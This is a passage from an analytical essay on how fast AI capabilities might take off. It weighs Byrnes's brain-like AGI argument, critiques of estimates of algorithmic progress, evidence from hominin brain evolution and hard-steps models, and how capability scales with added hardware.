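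The size of the genome limits how much evolution can have passed on. Leading language models have hundreds of gigabytes of parameters or more, while the genome holds less than one gigabyte of information for the entire body. It is too small to encode anything like a pretrained language model, but it could encode a well-tuned learning algorithm, drives that direct attention to useful things, and a schedule for when each part of the brain matures. All of this could fit in a few megabytes and still take a lot of searching to discover.

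Byrnes's gaming-GPU estimate therefore covers training a brain-like system, but not finding out what to train. If evolution mostly improved the algorithm, the estimate could be right and researchers could still need an enormous number of experiments to find that algorithm. Byrnes thinks neuroscience would make most of those experiments unnecessary. Once researchers understand in outline how the brain learns, he expects them to fill in the details quickly from some 100,000 existing papers. That would be a shortcut evolution never had, but no one has yet used those papers to build a brain-like system with any real ability.

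### Whether weaker versions would come first

The most detailed criticism of Byrnes's essay is a comment by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Greenblatt argues that somebody will have a worse version of the method before anybody has the complete one. Developers could combine that version with language models and use more hardware to make up for its inefficiency. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, a company with a much larger cluster of chips will train a system that automates large parts of AI research. The new method would then take some time to pass through the human range of ability, and would do so on expensive hardware and in public view.

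Imitating humans would help these early versions. Language models get most of their ability from pretraining on human text, which quickly brings them to roughly human performance. Greenblatt sees no reason why developers couldn't add this kind of training to a brain-like system and get useful results sooner.

Byrnes replies that people don't learn by imitation the way language models do. A model trained on a phrase in a certain context will start to produce it in that context, whereas a person who hears something baffling says "huh?" and tries to understand it. Byrnes thinks a module that made people repeat what they heard would hinder their learning. Greenblatt answers that people plainly do learn from other people's behaviour, whether or not this is called imitation. He cares whether developers can get some use out of human data, not whether the brain would use it in the same way.

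Greenblatt seems right. Developers have strong reasons to use every source of ability they have, and a hybrid wouldn't need to be elegant to sell. But Byrnes has a second reply: a hybrid no better than existing language models doesn't count against him, because his 0 to 30 person-years begin only when the new method does something that language models can't.

Another commenter argued that partial versions of the brain's method should work, because evolution proceeds by small steps that each have to be useful or at least harmless. The method therefore probably consists of many innovations that help individually. If there are 20 of them, researchers might find a few, build a mediocre or very expensive human-level AI, and then need years to find the rest. The commenter allowed that one innovation might account for most of the benefit.

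Someone else in the thread compared the brain to a steam engine. Engineers developed the modern engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but someone who copies one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. This is a good reply if researchers copy the brain, but it supports Byrnes less if they reach the same method by improving existing AI, because then they would be building a series of cruder machines themselves.

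### How much work followed the transformer

Greenblatt also pointed to language models as a precedent. He wrote that their core is simple enough to explain in a 30-page guide, yet developers needed many years of research to get from that core to current systems. Byrnes replied by asking what specifically the research had changed. He published his own answer, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, in February 2026, warning that he had written it quickly and was not an expert.

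Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard halves about every eight months. Byrnes thinks this gives the wrong impression. He thinks the core learning algorithm has probably improved less than tenfold in total since 2018, or around 30% a year, not counting the transformer itself or the choice of good settings for it.

He relies mainly on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They ran experiments to measure how much each of the main innovations of those years contributed. At small scale, the innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

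Byrnes attributes most of the remainder to two changes that help more as models grow: the switch from an older type of network to transformers, and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data. If transformers beat the older networks by some factor at the scale of 2018 and by ten times that factor at the scale of 2025, statistics would show an extra tenfold gain in algorithms over those seven years, even if nobody had changed the algorithm.

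Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small language model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, and training nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. He suggests that cheaper hardware plausibly accounts for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, fitting the software to the chips for 2.5 and better data for 8.

The speed of takeoff depends partly on how much work is left after a new method appears. If developers usually get close to the best possible efficiency soon after they adopt a method, whoever finds the brain's method will have little left to do. If they instead need thousands of person-years to find a long series of improvements, takeoff will be slower. Byrnes holds the first view and thinks the history of language models favours it, though he doesn't consider the evidence very strong. In a note added to *Foom & Doom 1* in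 July 2026, he wrote that talk of a long series of improvements is somewhat misleading, and that where it is true, the cause is language models' dependence on data and computing power, which brain-like AI wouldn't share.

Other estimates of progress are far higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds that the training computation needed to reach a given capability may fall by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, depending on how one averages the data. Its author expects a factor of about 20 for the coming year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200. This estimate covers everything that reduces the computation developers need to catch up with a given capability, whereas Byrnes's tenfold figure covers only the core learning algorithm and leaves out better data. The two estimates are therefore compatible, but the later work looks small only by Byrnes's narrower measure.

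That measure also leaves out some of the most important work. Byrnes lists several changes that he says can't really be measured as efficiency, including reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and training models to reason at length. Developers added these years after the transformer appeared, and current models depend on them for mathematics and programming. So the history of language models looks more like a simple core followed by a lot of necessary research, as Greenblatt said. Byrnes could answer that a brain-like system would learn and reason this way from the start. But that answer depends on the same assumption as the July note, that the new method will differ from language models in exactly the ways that make takeoff fast.

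### Whether the brain is near its limits

Another objection is that the brain may leave little room for improvement. The writer Jacob Cannell has argued that the brain already gets nearly as much computation out of its energy as physics allows, and that this makes a sudden jump to vastly superior machines unlikely.

The dispute over the brain's energy efficiency is about what to count. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, which at body temperature is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain uses 20 watts, and by common estimates its connections carry between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ signals a second. Each signal therefore uses roughly 7 to 70 million times the minimum for one bit, which looks very wasteful. Cannell replies that one signal is equivalent to many reliable bit operations, and that much of the energy goes into moving signals along the brain's wiring, which has its own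 minimum energy. His critics doubt that this second minimum is a law of physics and think it applies only to certain kinds of wire. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* who had followed the argument mostly sided with Cannell but said it had not ended in consensus.

Even if Cannell is right about energy, intelligence may not stop near the human level. A 20-megawatt data centre uses as much power as a million brains. Another participant in the thread argued similarly that more efficient hardware is only one of many ways for AI to surpass people, and that computers already do so in many areas without it. Most of the improvements on Byrnes's list, such as copying a system or giving it more neurons, also don't require a machine that is more energy-efficient than the brain.

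Cannell's view casts more doubt on the gaming GPU, because if brains are extremely efficient and chips are not, one chip may be nowhere near enough. The commenter who sided with Cannell argued that counting arithmetic operations makes chips look better than they are, because the brain's strength lies in moving information between a huge number of connections. The commenter reported that, on a measure of that kind, matching one brain would take about 5,000 modern GPUs, but this figure came from an AI model and the commenter hadn't checked it, so it deserves little weight. If the figure were right, a lone researcher could not build the system, but any large AI company could with a small part of its existing hardware. The brain's efficiency therefore affects who could start a takeoff like Byrnes's more than how fast it would go.

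### The Riemann hypothesis and the role of language models

Byrnes also used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, to answer the objection that someone would have found the method already. Nobody had proved the conjecture, despite a long-standing million-dollar prize. He imagined an opponent saying that a proof so hard to find must be extraordinarily intricate, and replied that it might be but didn't have to be, since many proofs are elegant in hindsight.

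On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof is correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checking programs had accepted it.

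*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge described the work. He had been trying to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he steered the project towards the right version of the full problem. Claude then produced dozens of steps that astonished him and, he wrote, "far outpaced me near the finish line". The letter's timeline runs from October 6, when OpenAI announced a related result, to November 16. Anthropic had reported an earlier attempt in August, in which Claude failed to settle the hypothesis but found a new related result.

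Byrnes's basic point still holds. A proof was possible all along, and people could infer little from its absence about how far off it was. According to Mowshowitz, forecasts on Metaculus put the proof in the 2040s in July, and still put it around 2035 just before the announcement.

However, this proof is not something simple that people overlooked. Leo Torres (2026) reports in *No. 035*, a newsletter on AI and science, that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge expects other mathematicians to simplify it massively, perhaps very soon. Unless they do, the Riemann hypothesis fits the view of Byrnes's imagined opponent better than Byrnes's own, since people seem to have missed the proof for 167 years partly because it was so intricate.

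The proof is stronger evidence against what Byrnes expected of language models. He wrote in 2025 that they would be useful in research in the way that Google and programming libraries are, and would never work as autonomous researchers do. Claude did not work autonomously on this proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that the result, unlike other recent ones from AI, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it. But Claude supplied the decisive steps, which a search engine doesn't do. The other recent results are even stronger evidence. Torres mentions 377 that OpenAI released in October, most of which its models produced from a single prompt, so Byrnes's expectation has turned out to be wrong, at least in mathematics.

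He can still point out that mathematics is unusual. A computer can check a proof, so developers can train models on a huge number of problems with clear right answers. Nobody can check a business plan that way, and the proof doesn't show that a language model could found and run a company. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, expects the same methods to work for anything people can definitely test, including making better AI.

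New learning algorithms are fairly easy to test, especially if Byrnes is right that training takes one GPU. A company could then have language models propose and try thousands of designs a week. Byrnes considered the possibility that language models would find the new method and said he wasn't sure he cared, because his subject is what happens afterwards. But if they did find it, the discovery would more likely come from a large company than from a small, obscure group, and might come sooner than he expects. If companies search this way for several years without finding anything much better than the transformer, that will be evidence against a simple undiscovered core.

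Progress in language models also changes what Byrnes's estimate of zero to two years would mean. He counts from when the new AI does something impressive that language models can't do. In 2025 that might have been original research, but by the end of 2026 it would have to be something harder than many of the best results in mathematics. Even if the new method went from that point to superintelligence within two years, as he estimates, the whole takeoff could last much longer, because language models would already have made part of the progress.

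## What human evolution says about returns to intelligence

Byrnes uses the brain as an example of a learning method that works, and the small size of the genome as evidence that the method is simple. The course of human evolution can also provide evidence about the speed of takeoff. If each gain in intelligence had taken evolution far longer than the last, AI developers might expect progress to get harder in the same way, and takeoff would slow down as it went. Yudkowsky (2013) argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that the fossils show no such slowing.

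### How fast brains grew

Hominins are humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees, six or seven million years ago. Brains rarely fossilise but skulls do, so researchers estimate brain size from the volume of the braincase. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) gives average volumes for each hominin species and for chimpanzees (405 ml).

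| Species | Approximate date | Average volume |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | 7 million years ago | 360–370 ml (one skull) |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 million years ago | 446 ml |
| *Homo ergaster* (early African *Homo erectus*) | 1.9–1.5 million years ago | 825 ml |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 700,000–300,000 years ago | 1,227 ml |
| *Homo sapiens*, Ice Age | 300,000–12,000 years ago | 1,499 ml |
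| *Homo sapiens*, living people | today | 1,330 ml |

Yudkowsky compares the roughly 3.2 million years evolution took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* with the 1.8 million it took to get from there to *Homo sapiens*. If the second step had been ten times as hard, it might have taken 32 million years. He admits that these are just three named points in the fossil record, and that the comparison works only if intelligence improved by similar amounts in both intervals. Since nobody can measure that, he relies on evidence from tools, campfires, throat shape and brain size, and judges that progress was steady or slightly accelerating.

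The volumes in the table roughly support him. They rose by a factor of about 1.85 from *Australopithecus afarensis* to *Homo ergaster* and about 1.8 from *Homo ergaster* to Ice Age *Homo sapiens*. Each rise took a little under two million years.

Researchers disagree about how steadily brain size increased during human evolution. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) finds two periods of growth, from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago and from 700,000 to 10,000 years ago, each after a long period with little change. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) analyses 285 specimens, allowing for body size and for uncertainty about how the species were related. It finds gradual growth within species, and faster growth in later species. In both accounts, growth did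 not slow as brains approached the modern size. The exception is the recent shrinkage of about 11%, which came just before and during the period in which people invented farming, writing and science.

### What larger brains show

Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference between termite-fishing and landing on the Moon comes from how the human brain works, rather than from its being three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Evolution can change the size of an organ quickly, so if an enlarged *Australopithecus* brain had been enough to make a human, humans would probably have appeared much sooner. He therefore rejects the inference that tripling an AI's hardware might produce a similar jump in ability. In *New report*, his announcement of the paper, he wrote that brain growth should count as evidence about fitness, and "not as direct evidence about an intelligence scaling factor from brain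 size".

The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, which could otherwise go to, say, the immune system. Evolution tends to shift energy between the brain and the rest of the body until a little more would add about the same amount to fitness (success in leaving descendants) in either. Now suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy. If extra thinking adds little to fitness, the brain will shrink and the rest of the body will use the energy saved, just as someone whose rooms are already bright enough spends less on lighting after buying efficient bulbs. If extra thinking adds a lot, the brain will grow, because each unit of energy now produces more thinking.

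Yudkowsky concludes from the growth of hominin brains that hominins with larger brains thought better, that those who thought better left more descendants, and that improved wiring probably made extra brain tissue more valuable.

Fossil skulls can't be used to measure the returns to intelligence, but they rule out the claim that evolution needed a hundred times more brain tissue to get from *Australopithecus* to us. Yudkowsky uses this against people who say that steady gains in intelligence always take exponentially more hardware. But the brain's wiring improved over the same period, and the skulls would look the same if better wiring had made up for steeply diminishing returns to extra tissue. So the fossils can't show that a fixed design improves quickly with more hardware. Yudkowsky thinks an AI might start to improve explosively just from being given far more computing power, but he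 sees very little way to estimate how likely that is.

Other evidence also points to wiring. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues counted about 86 billion neurons in the human brain and estimated roughly 28 billion for the chimpanzee, about what would be expected for primate brains of those sizes. An elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, nearly all of them in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* notes that *Homo floresiensis*, a metre-tall hominin with a braincase of about 430 ml, made sophisticated tools. Tattersall and colleagues point out that hominins began making stone tools before 2.8 million years ago without any matching growth in their brains.

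Human brain size doesn't limit AI either. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, which could explain why nobody has a brain three times the normal size even if such a brain would be superintelligent. Yudkowsky doubts that this limit was tight, since Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people do today. He accepts that selection for larger brains must have been weak in recent times, and that the returns to size, or to intelligence itself, may have levelled off.

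### Whether stronger selection hid rising difficulty

Intervals in the fossil record measure time, but the amount of evolutionary search for improvements to a trait also depends on how strongly selection favors that trait. Success in competition between hominins probably depended increasingly on intelligence. If selection for intelligence became a thousand times stronger, later improvements could have been much harder to find than earlier ones and still have evolved just as quickly.

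Yudkowsky has two replies. The first is that some mutations help only once others have spread, so they have to spread in order, and stronger selection can't make a long series of them happen in a short time. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate us from the common ancestor with chimpanzees, and our brains still look like enlarged chimpanzee brains.

The second argument comes from population genetics. If a mutation raises its bearer's expected number of offspring by a fraction *s* in a population of *N*, the chance that it spreads to everyone is about 2*s*, and spreading takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations. With a 3% advantage in a population of 500,000, the chance is 6% and the spread takes 875 generations, or about 22,000 years. With a 0.3% advantage, the chance is 0.6% and the spread takes nearly 220,000 years. If improvements to the mind had brought smaller and smaller advantages,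 the mind's evolution would have nearly stopped. So the later improvements must still have given their bearers large advantages.

This puts a lower limit on the fitness gained from each mutation, which isn't the same as the intelligence gained. Yudkowsky acknowledges that a tiny mental advantage could bring a large reproductive one if, for example, everyone wants to mate with whoever seems cleverest. But he thinks only a contrived reading of the record would produce diminishing returns this way.

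He also argues that if returns had diminished, other species would have nearly caught up with us. Some did, including Neanderthals, whose brains averaged 1,415 ml and who died out only about 40,000 years ago. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that humans have caused the extinction of all other hominins and now occupy their niche, so the lack of living rivals is poor evidence about how hard it was for one to evolve.

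### Culture as the cause of the jump

Culture is a less contrived explanation of how a small mental improvement could bring a large advantage. Humans vastly outnumber chimpanzees and pool what they learn, and discoveries such as electricity depend on this. Comparing the two species' achievements therefore overstates the difference between one human brain and one chimpanzee brain.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay on whether human evolution supports a fast takeoff, cites work by Lewis and Laland on how accurately animals copy skills. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill lasts for ten attempts on average before somebody gets it wrong. At 95% it lasts for twenty, and at 99% for a hundred. Slightly better learners can therefore build up far more knowledge, and an animal that gets more from its group's knowledge will leave more descendants. The fitness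 returns to intelligence could rise this way even if intelligence were getting harder to improve.

If culture caused most of the jump, a species may get that gain only once. Yudkowsky takes this seriously but doubts that humans have already got most of the benefit of culture. People pass on only a small part of what they know through speech and writing, whereas AI systems could copy whole skills exactly. The printing press also seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing did, which would be odd if most of the benefit came from the first crude communication. He concedes that going from no shared knowledge to a little could still be worth more than going from a little to all of it, and that growth records are unlikely to settle the question.

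Language models learn from human text, so they start with much of human culture and won't repeat the hominins' jump from almost no culture to some. Exact copying of skills between systems might bring another jump, but the hominin record contains no example of such copying.

The case for culture also has a weakness. Modern humans are unusual in many ways, and *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* warns against assuming that any one of them caused our success. For example, chihuahuas are much more loyal and harmless than wolves, but nobody thinks their ancestors took off because they had an untapped capacity for loyalty.

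### Christiano's reply

Christiano's objection applies whether human power came mostly from brains or from culture. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes him as arguing that if evolution had mainly been selecting for technological ability, the difference between chimpanzees and humans would suggest that "tripling compute" and a little fine-tuning can radically expand power. But chimpanzees don't live by technology or science, so there was little selection for either. Evolution could easily have gone millions of years without making simple changes that would have made them much better at both. Evolution also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from teaching the next generation, even if the group gains a great deal.

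AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems at every stage. They will probably make each simple improvement when it becomes available, so usefulness should rise smoothly.

This is a good answer to anyone who expects AI to make a sudden jump at about the human level because hominins did. It is weaker against Yudkowsky's claim about returns, since he also thinks that selection for intelligence grew stronger, and claims only that improvements did not become much harder to get. Both could be right, in which case developers would make steady progress without it becoming much harder. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, which mostly sides with Christiano, even concludes that anyone who had assumed evolution was selecting for intelligence all along should now think that intelligence takes less work to develop than they supposed.

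*Continuing the takeoffs debate* splits Christiano's reply into two premises and gives 50% confidence to the first, that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, a response to the essay, argues that this premise is almost certain because humans evolved, and the only alternative is one extraordinarily lucky mutation that changed many things at once.

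The second premise, that people will continually pursue every simple and powerful improvement to AI, gets a probability of only 30%. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in the book *Perceptrons*. Developers also leave most of the design work to the training process, and may reward whatever is easy to measure while hoping for broader ability. They could then miss an important skill for much the same reason that evolution did. If computing power keeps growing in the meantime, finding that skill late could cause a larger jump in ability than finding it early.

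The low figure seems fair for a premise that contains the word "every". But Christiano needs only a weaker premise. Developers can miss many improvements and still make smooth progress, as long as no single one is worth as much as culture was to hominins.

### Evolution's difficulties and engineers' difficulties

Yudkowsky argues that each stage should be easier for engineers than it was for evolution, because evolution can't plan ahead. Wheels that turn freely are very efficient, but evolution has produced them only a handful of times because half a wheel is useless, while an engineer can picture the whole wheel before building it.

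He then imagines that engineers need 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus*, and asks whether they might need another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*. He would be astonished if they did, because evolution took hundreds of millions of years to reach *Homo erectus* and less than two million more to reach *Homo sapiens*. Most of the structures in a human brain are also in a chimpanzee's. He compares human intelligence to the icing on a cake, and thinks it would be strange if engineers could bake the cake but not ice it.

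AI has not gained abilities in the order evolution did. AI systems now prove hard theorems, but no robot moves through a forest as well as a chimpanzee. Yudkowsky allowed for something like this in a footnote, saying that if the second stage proved slow, engineers must have matched *Homo erectus* on most problems without building anything like its brain. Evolution's timetable is therefore weak evidence about how fast language models will improve. It would be better evidence about a system that learns as the brain does, like the one Byrnes expects.

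Engineers also cannot simply rerun evolution on computers. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating the neurons of every animal over a billion years of evolution, and finishing within one year, would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second. A million Nvidia H100 chips at full speed perform about 10²¹, one ten-billionth of the low estimate. Engineers could need far less computation if they selected only for intelligence, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the total by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵.

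### Planets where intelligence never evolved

A more basic problem with learning from our own evolution is that everyone who wonders how easily intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did. This is true whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect. It undermines the simple argument that since blind evolution produced intelligence, intelligence can't be very hard to produce.

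How much this selection effect undermines the argument depends on an unsettled dispute in philosophy. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all observers of some kind. Every evolved observer finds that intelligence evolved, so our existence is no evidence about whether it evolves easily. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that people should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Someone who began undecided would then think easy evolution 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as hard evolution, and almost no fossil evidence could change their mind. The same assumption also implies that the universe certainly contains infinitely many observers like us, if there was any chance of that to begin with. Shulman and Bostrom therefore also ask what we can learn without the Self-Indication Assumption.

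Octopuses, crows and elephants all evolved intelligence separately from us. Octopuses remember, communicate visually and use tools, yet our last common ancestor with them was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. We would exist even if octopuses weren't clever, so their intelligence is evidence that evolution can get from a primitive nervous system to a fairly capable brain without extraordinary luck. It doesn't show that nervous systems were easy to evolve in the first place, or that an octopus's kind of intelligence could develop into ours.

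Timing is the other source of evidence. Imagine that many people each have one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and that every lock takes ten hours or more on average. The few who succeed will have spent about ten minutes on each lock and have about ten minutes left, even if one of the locks takes a million years on average. The time left over is evidence of how many hard locks there were, though the time spent on each lock doesn't show which was hardest.

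A "hard step" is one that evolution would normally not complete while a planet is habitable. The Sun will probably make Earth uninhabitable in a little over a billion years, so evolution produced human intelligence with about a fifth of the habitable period left. The chance of completing *n* hard steps by time *t* is proportional to *t* to the power *n*. With seven hard steps, only about 21% of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as Earth did. With twenty, it would be about 1%. Human evolution is therefore very unlikely to have depended on hundreds of hard steps.

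Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step has occurred since humans and chimpanzees split. Yudkowsky thinks the interval is too short for even one. In a simple model with seven hard steps over 4.5 billion years, the chance that the last step took less than six million years is about 0.8%. But the wait for a step begins as soon as any animal could take it. If various mammals of the past 50 million years could have taken the last step, the chance is about 6.5%, so one very lucky step, such as language, is still possible. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) surveyed eight published lists of candidate hard steps, and all of them included the origin of *Homo sapiens*.

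Mills and colleagues suspect that there were no hard steps. They propose that Earth's surface became suitable for complex life only late, and that evolution then proceeded fairly predictably. They don't claim to have refuted the older hard-steps model. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* notes that the older model gives the simplest explanation of why we see no intelligent life elsewhere. If Mills and colleagues are right, our evolution was less of a fluke, and the selection effect distorts our view of it less.

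The selection effect also weakens part of Yudkowsky's argument from brain growth. Any observers will find that their ancestors' brains grew large enough to produce observers, so the fact that returns held up to the human level is not very informative. But observers could have found that this growth slowed over time, and we did not. Tattersall and colleagues add that brains grew independently in at least three lineages of the genus *Homo*, and our existence required growth in only one of them. These lineages were close relatives, so they may all have benefited from the same lucky change in a common ancestor, but after that, larger brains seem to have evolved fairly easily.

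## What it means for capability to grow rapidly with hardware

The claim that an AI architecture "would improve fast with more hardware", which hominin fossils can't settle, is too vague to test. To make it testable, write capability as a function of three things:

C = f(a, H, t)

Here *a* is the architecture, *H* is the amount of hardware and *t* is the time since the system got that hardware. An architecture's *hardware response* is the percentage by which its capability rises when its hardware rises by 1%. Economists call this an elasticity. If 1% more hardware brings 0.5% more capability, the hardware response is 0.5.

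Suppose design A doubles its capability with each tenfold rise in hardware, while design B doubles its capability with each doubling of hardware. A's hardware response is about 0.3, and B's is 1. If a company rents 100 times more hardware, A becomes 4 times as capable and B becomes 100 times as capable.

The claim also has to specify a range of hardware and a deadline. If B's response were 1 for the first tenfold rise and 0.3 after that, the same 100 times more hardware would make it only 20 times as capable. A hundredfold gain that takes thirty years to appear is not a fast takeoff. A testable claim might be: "Between 1,000 and 100,000 chips, this architecture has a hardware response of at least 1 on a stated measure, and the gain appears within a month." This claim would be false if capability had only tripled a month after the developers went from 1,000 chips to 10,000.

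This test has to keep the architecture fixed. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that DeepSeek used about 2.8 million hours of chip time for the final training run of its V3 model, while Meta used about 31 million hours on more powerful chips for Llama 3.1. DeepSeek made up the difference with better algorithms. Someone who compared only these two strong models might conclude that hardware hardly matters. A small test could also underestimate how much an architecture gains from more hardware, because some advances, such as the switch to transformers, help more as models grow.

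### Why the measure of capability matters

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) studied chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. In all five, steady gains took exponential growth in computing power. A tenfold increase improved three-day weather forecasts by a third of a degree and raised chess programs by 242 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. In chess, this is because each extra move a program looks ahead multiplies the number of positions it must examine. If each player has ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means examining a million.

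The hardware response appears to fall towards zero here because it is measured by percentage gains in Elo, which are meaningless since Elo ratings have no natural zero. Differences in Elo do have a fixed meaning in terms of odds, with a 400-point lead making a player's odds ten to one. An extra 242 points therefore multiplies a program's odds against any given opponent by four. Measured by odds, chess programs have a constant hardware response of about 0.6.

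Part of that gain may have come from better software, because Thompson and colleagues compared different programs from six decades. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 experiment, slowed down a single program, Stockfish 8. Stockfish lost about 550 points when its computing power was cut by a factor of roughly 1,500, or about 170 points for each factor of ten. That gives a hardware response of about 0.4.

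Language models raise the same problem. According to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), influential results from 2020 imply that halving a model's prediction error takes about a million times more computing power. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the error, the hardware response is only 0.05. The essay adds that AI's real-world effects may grow much faster than accuracy measured this way.

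*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) explains one way capability could grow rapidly with hardware. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability *p* and can't recover from a mistake. The longest task it completes at least half the time then has about ln(½)/ln(*p*) steps. This is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so a gain of less than one percentage point lets the model complete tasks ten times as long. Real models don't fit these assumptions exactly. Many make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, though the researchers did not find this problem in models that reason before answering.

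A change of scale can also make small improvements look like an explosion. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) gives the example of a chess program whose intelligence *I* approaches 1, the value for perfect play. If we plot 1/(1 − *I*) instead, the curve goes to infinity, although the program is only getting slightly better at chess. Hutter thinks the original scale is more plausible in this case.

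I don't think any single scale is right for every purpose. For takeoff, a sensible choice is how much useful research a system can complete in a month, since that directly affects how soon a better system arrives. Research output is much harder to measure than prediction error.

### Four uses of added hardware

Developers can use extra chips to run a system faster, run more copies of it, build a larger model or train a model for longer. An architecture may gain much more capability from some of these uses than from others.

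Computers have a large speed advantage over brains. Yudkowsky notes that neurons can fire only about 100 times a second, while an ordinary processor in 2013 could carry out about a billion operations per second, one after another. But a program doesn't run a hundred times faster on a hundred processors, because software has to divide the work between them and some steps need the results of others. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an essay from 2018, argues that finding good ways to divide the work would take a long time.

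More thinking can help a great deal. Sinha and colleagues had models look up numbers in a list and keep a running total. Without reasoning first, DeepSeek-V3 failed within four steps, while R1, the version that reasons, managed more than 100. On other tasks, the gains level off. *ResearchGym* (2026), which tested AI agents on real AI research problems, found that their results typically stopped improving after about nine hours. After that, the agents used much of the extra computation for retries, debugging and repeating similar experiments. If such an agent and its experiments ran 100 times faster, it would stop improving after about five minutes.

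Running more copies is the quickest use of new chips, because the model already exists. How much the copies add depends on how well they work together. Yudkowsky's example is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov played a team of more than 50,000 people over the internet, with about 5,000 voting on a typical move. The team played far better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov still won. He was reading the team's online discussions, so the game is weaker evidence than it seems. AI copies would have an advantage over the team, because they could all have the skill of the best player. Yudkowsky thinks that human science gains much more from an extra decade than from extra scientists, and he mostly blames human institutions. If he is right, extra AI copies might add more than extra people do.

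Larger models can do things that several copies of a small model can't. In the running-total experiment, most of the small models made almost no mistakes on the first step, but larger models kept the total correct for many more steps. Combining the answers of several parallel runs didn't produce the same gain.

More training can improve a model even if its size and its ability to predict text stay the same. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan therefore cautions against using pretraining loss alone to set limits on AI development, which Pachocki's proposal might encourage companies to do.

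A company can use added hardware to start more copies of an AI system within hours, but a larger model needs a new training run. Added hardware could therefore drive a takeoff lasting days mainly by making AI systems faster and more numerous.

### Speed and intelligence

Hutter argues that a "speed explosion" need not be an intelligence explosion. He imagines a virtual world of software minds, running on a computer that keeps getting more powerful. If the extra power speeds up the minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice only that the world outside appears to slow down. If the power goes into adding inhabitants, no individual becomes smarter. Their society might become more intelligent as a whole, as an ant colony seems smarter than an ant, but Hutter sees no guarantee that this continues as the society grows.

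Speeding up one mind while its surroundings stay the same is more useful. The mind can think longer about each thing it observes, so it should make better decisions. But it also gets less new information for each hour of thought, and Hutter suspects there is a limit to what anyone can work out from a fixed amount of information.

Some tasks have a limit on how intelligently they can be done. A program that already plays noughts and crosses perfectly can't play it more intelligently on a faster computer. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it takes far too much computation, so more hardware keeps helping in practice. Hutter doubts that people are anywhere near such a limit in the world as a whole. He points out that we are more intelligent than dogs and not merely faster, which suggests that something could be more intelligent than us in the same way.

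Hutter accepts that it is hard to clearly separate speed from intelligence. A chess program finds better moves when it has more time, so a faster one plays better. But he notes that in complicated learning problems, many algorithms stop improving before they reach the best possible answer. An architecture in the fast region would have to keep making better decisions with more computation, well past the human level.

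Speed alone could still matter enormously. An AI no cleverer than a good researcher, but 100 times faster, would do a century of thinking in a year. How much research it completed in that year would depend on how much of the work is thinking.

### Work that hardware cannot speed up

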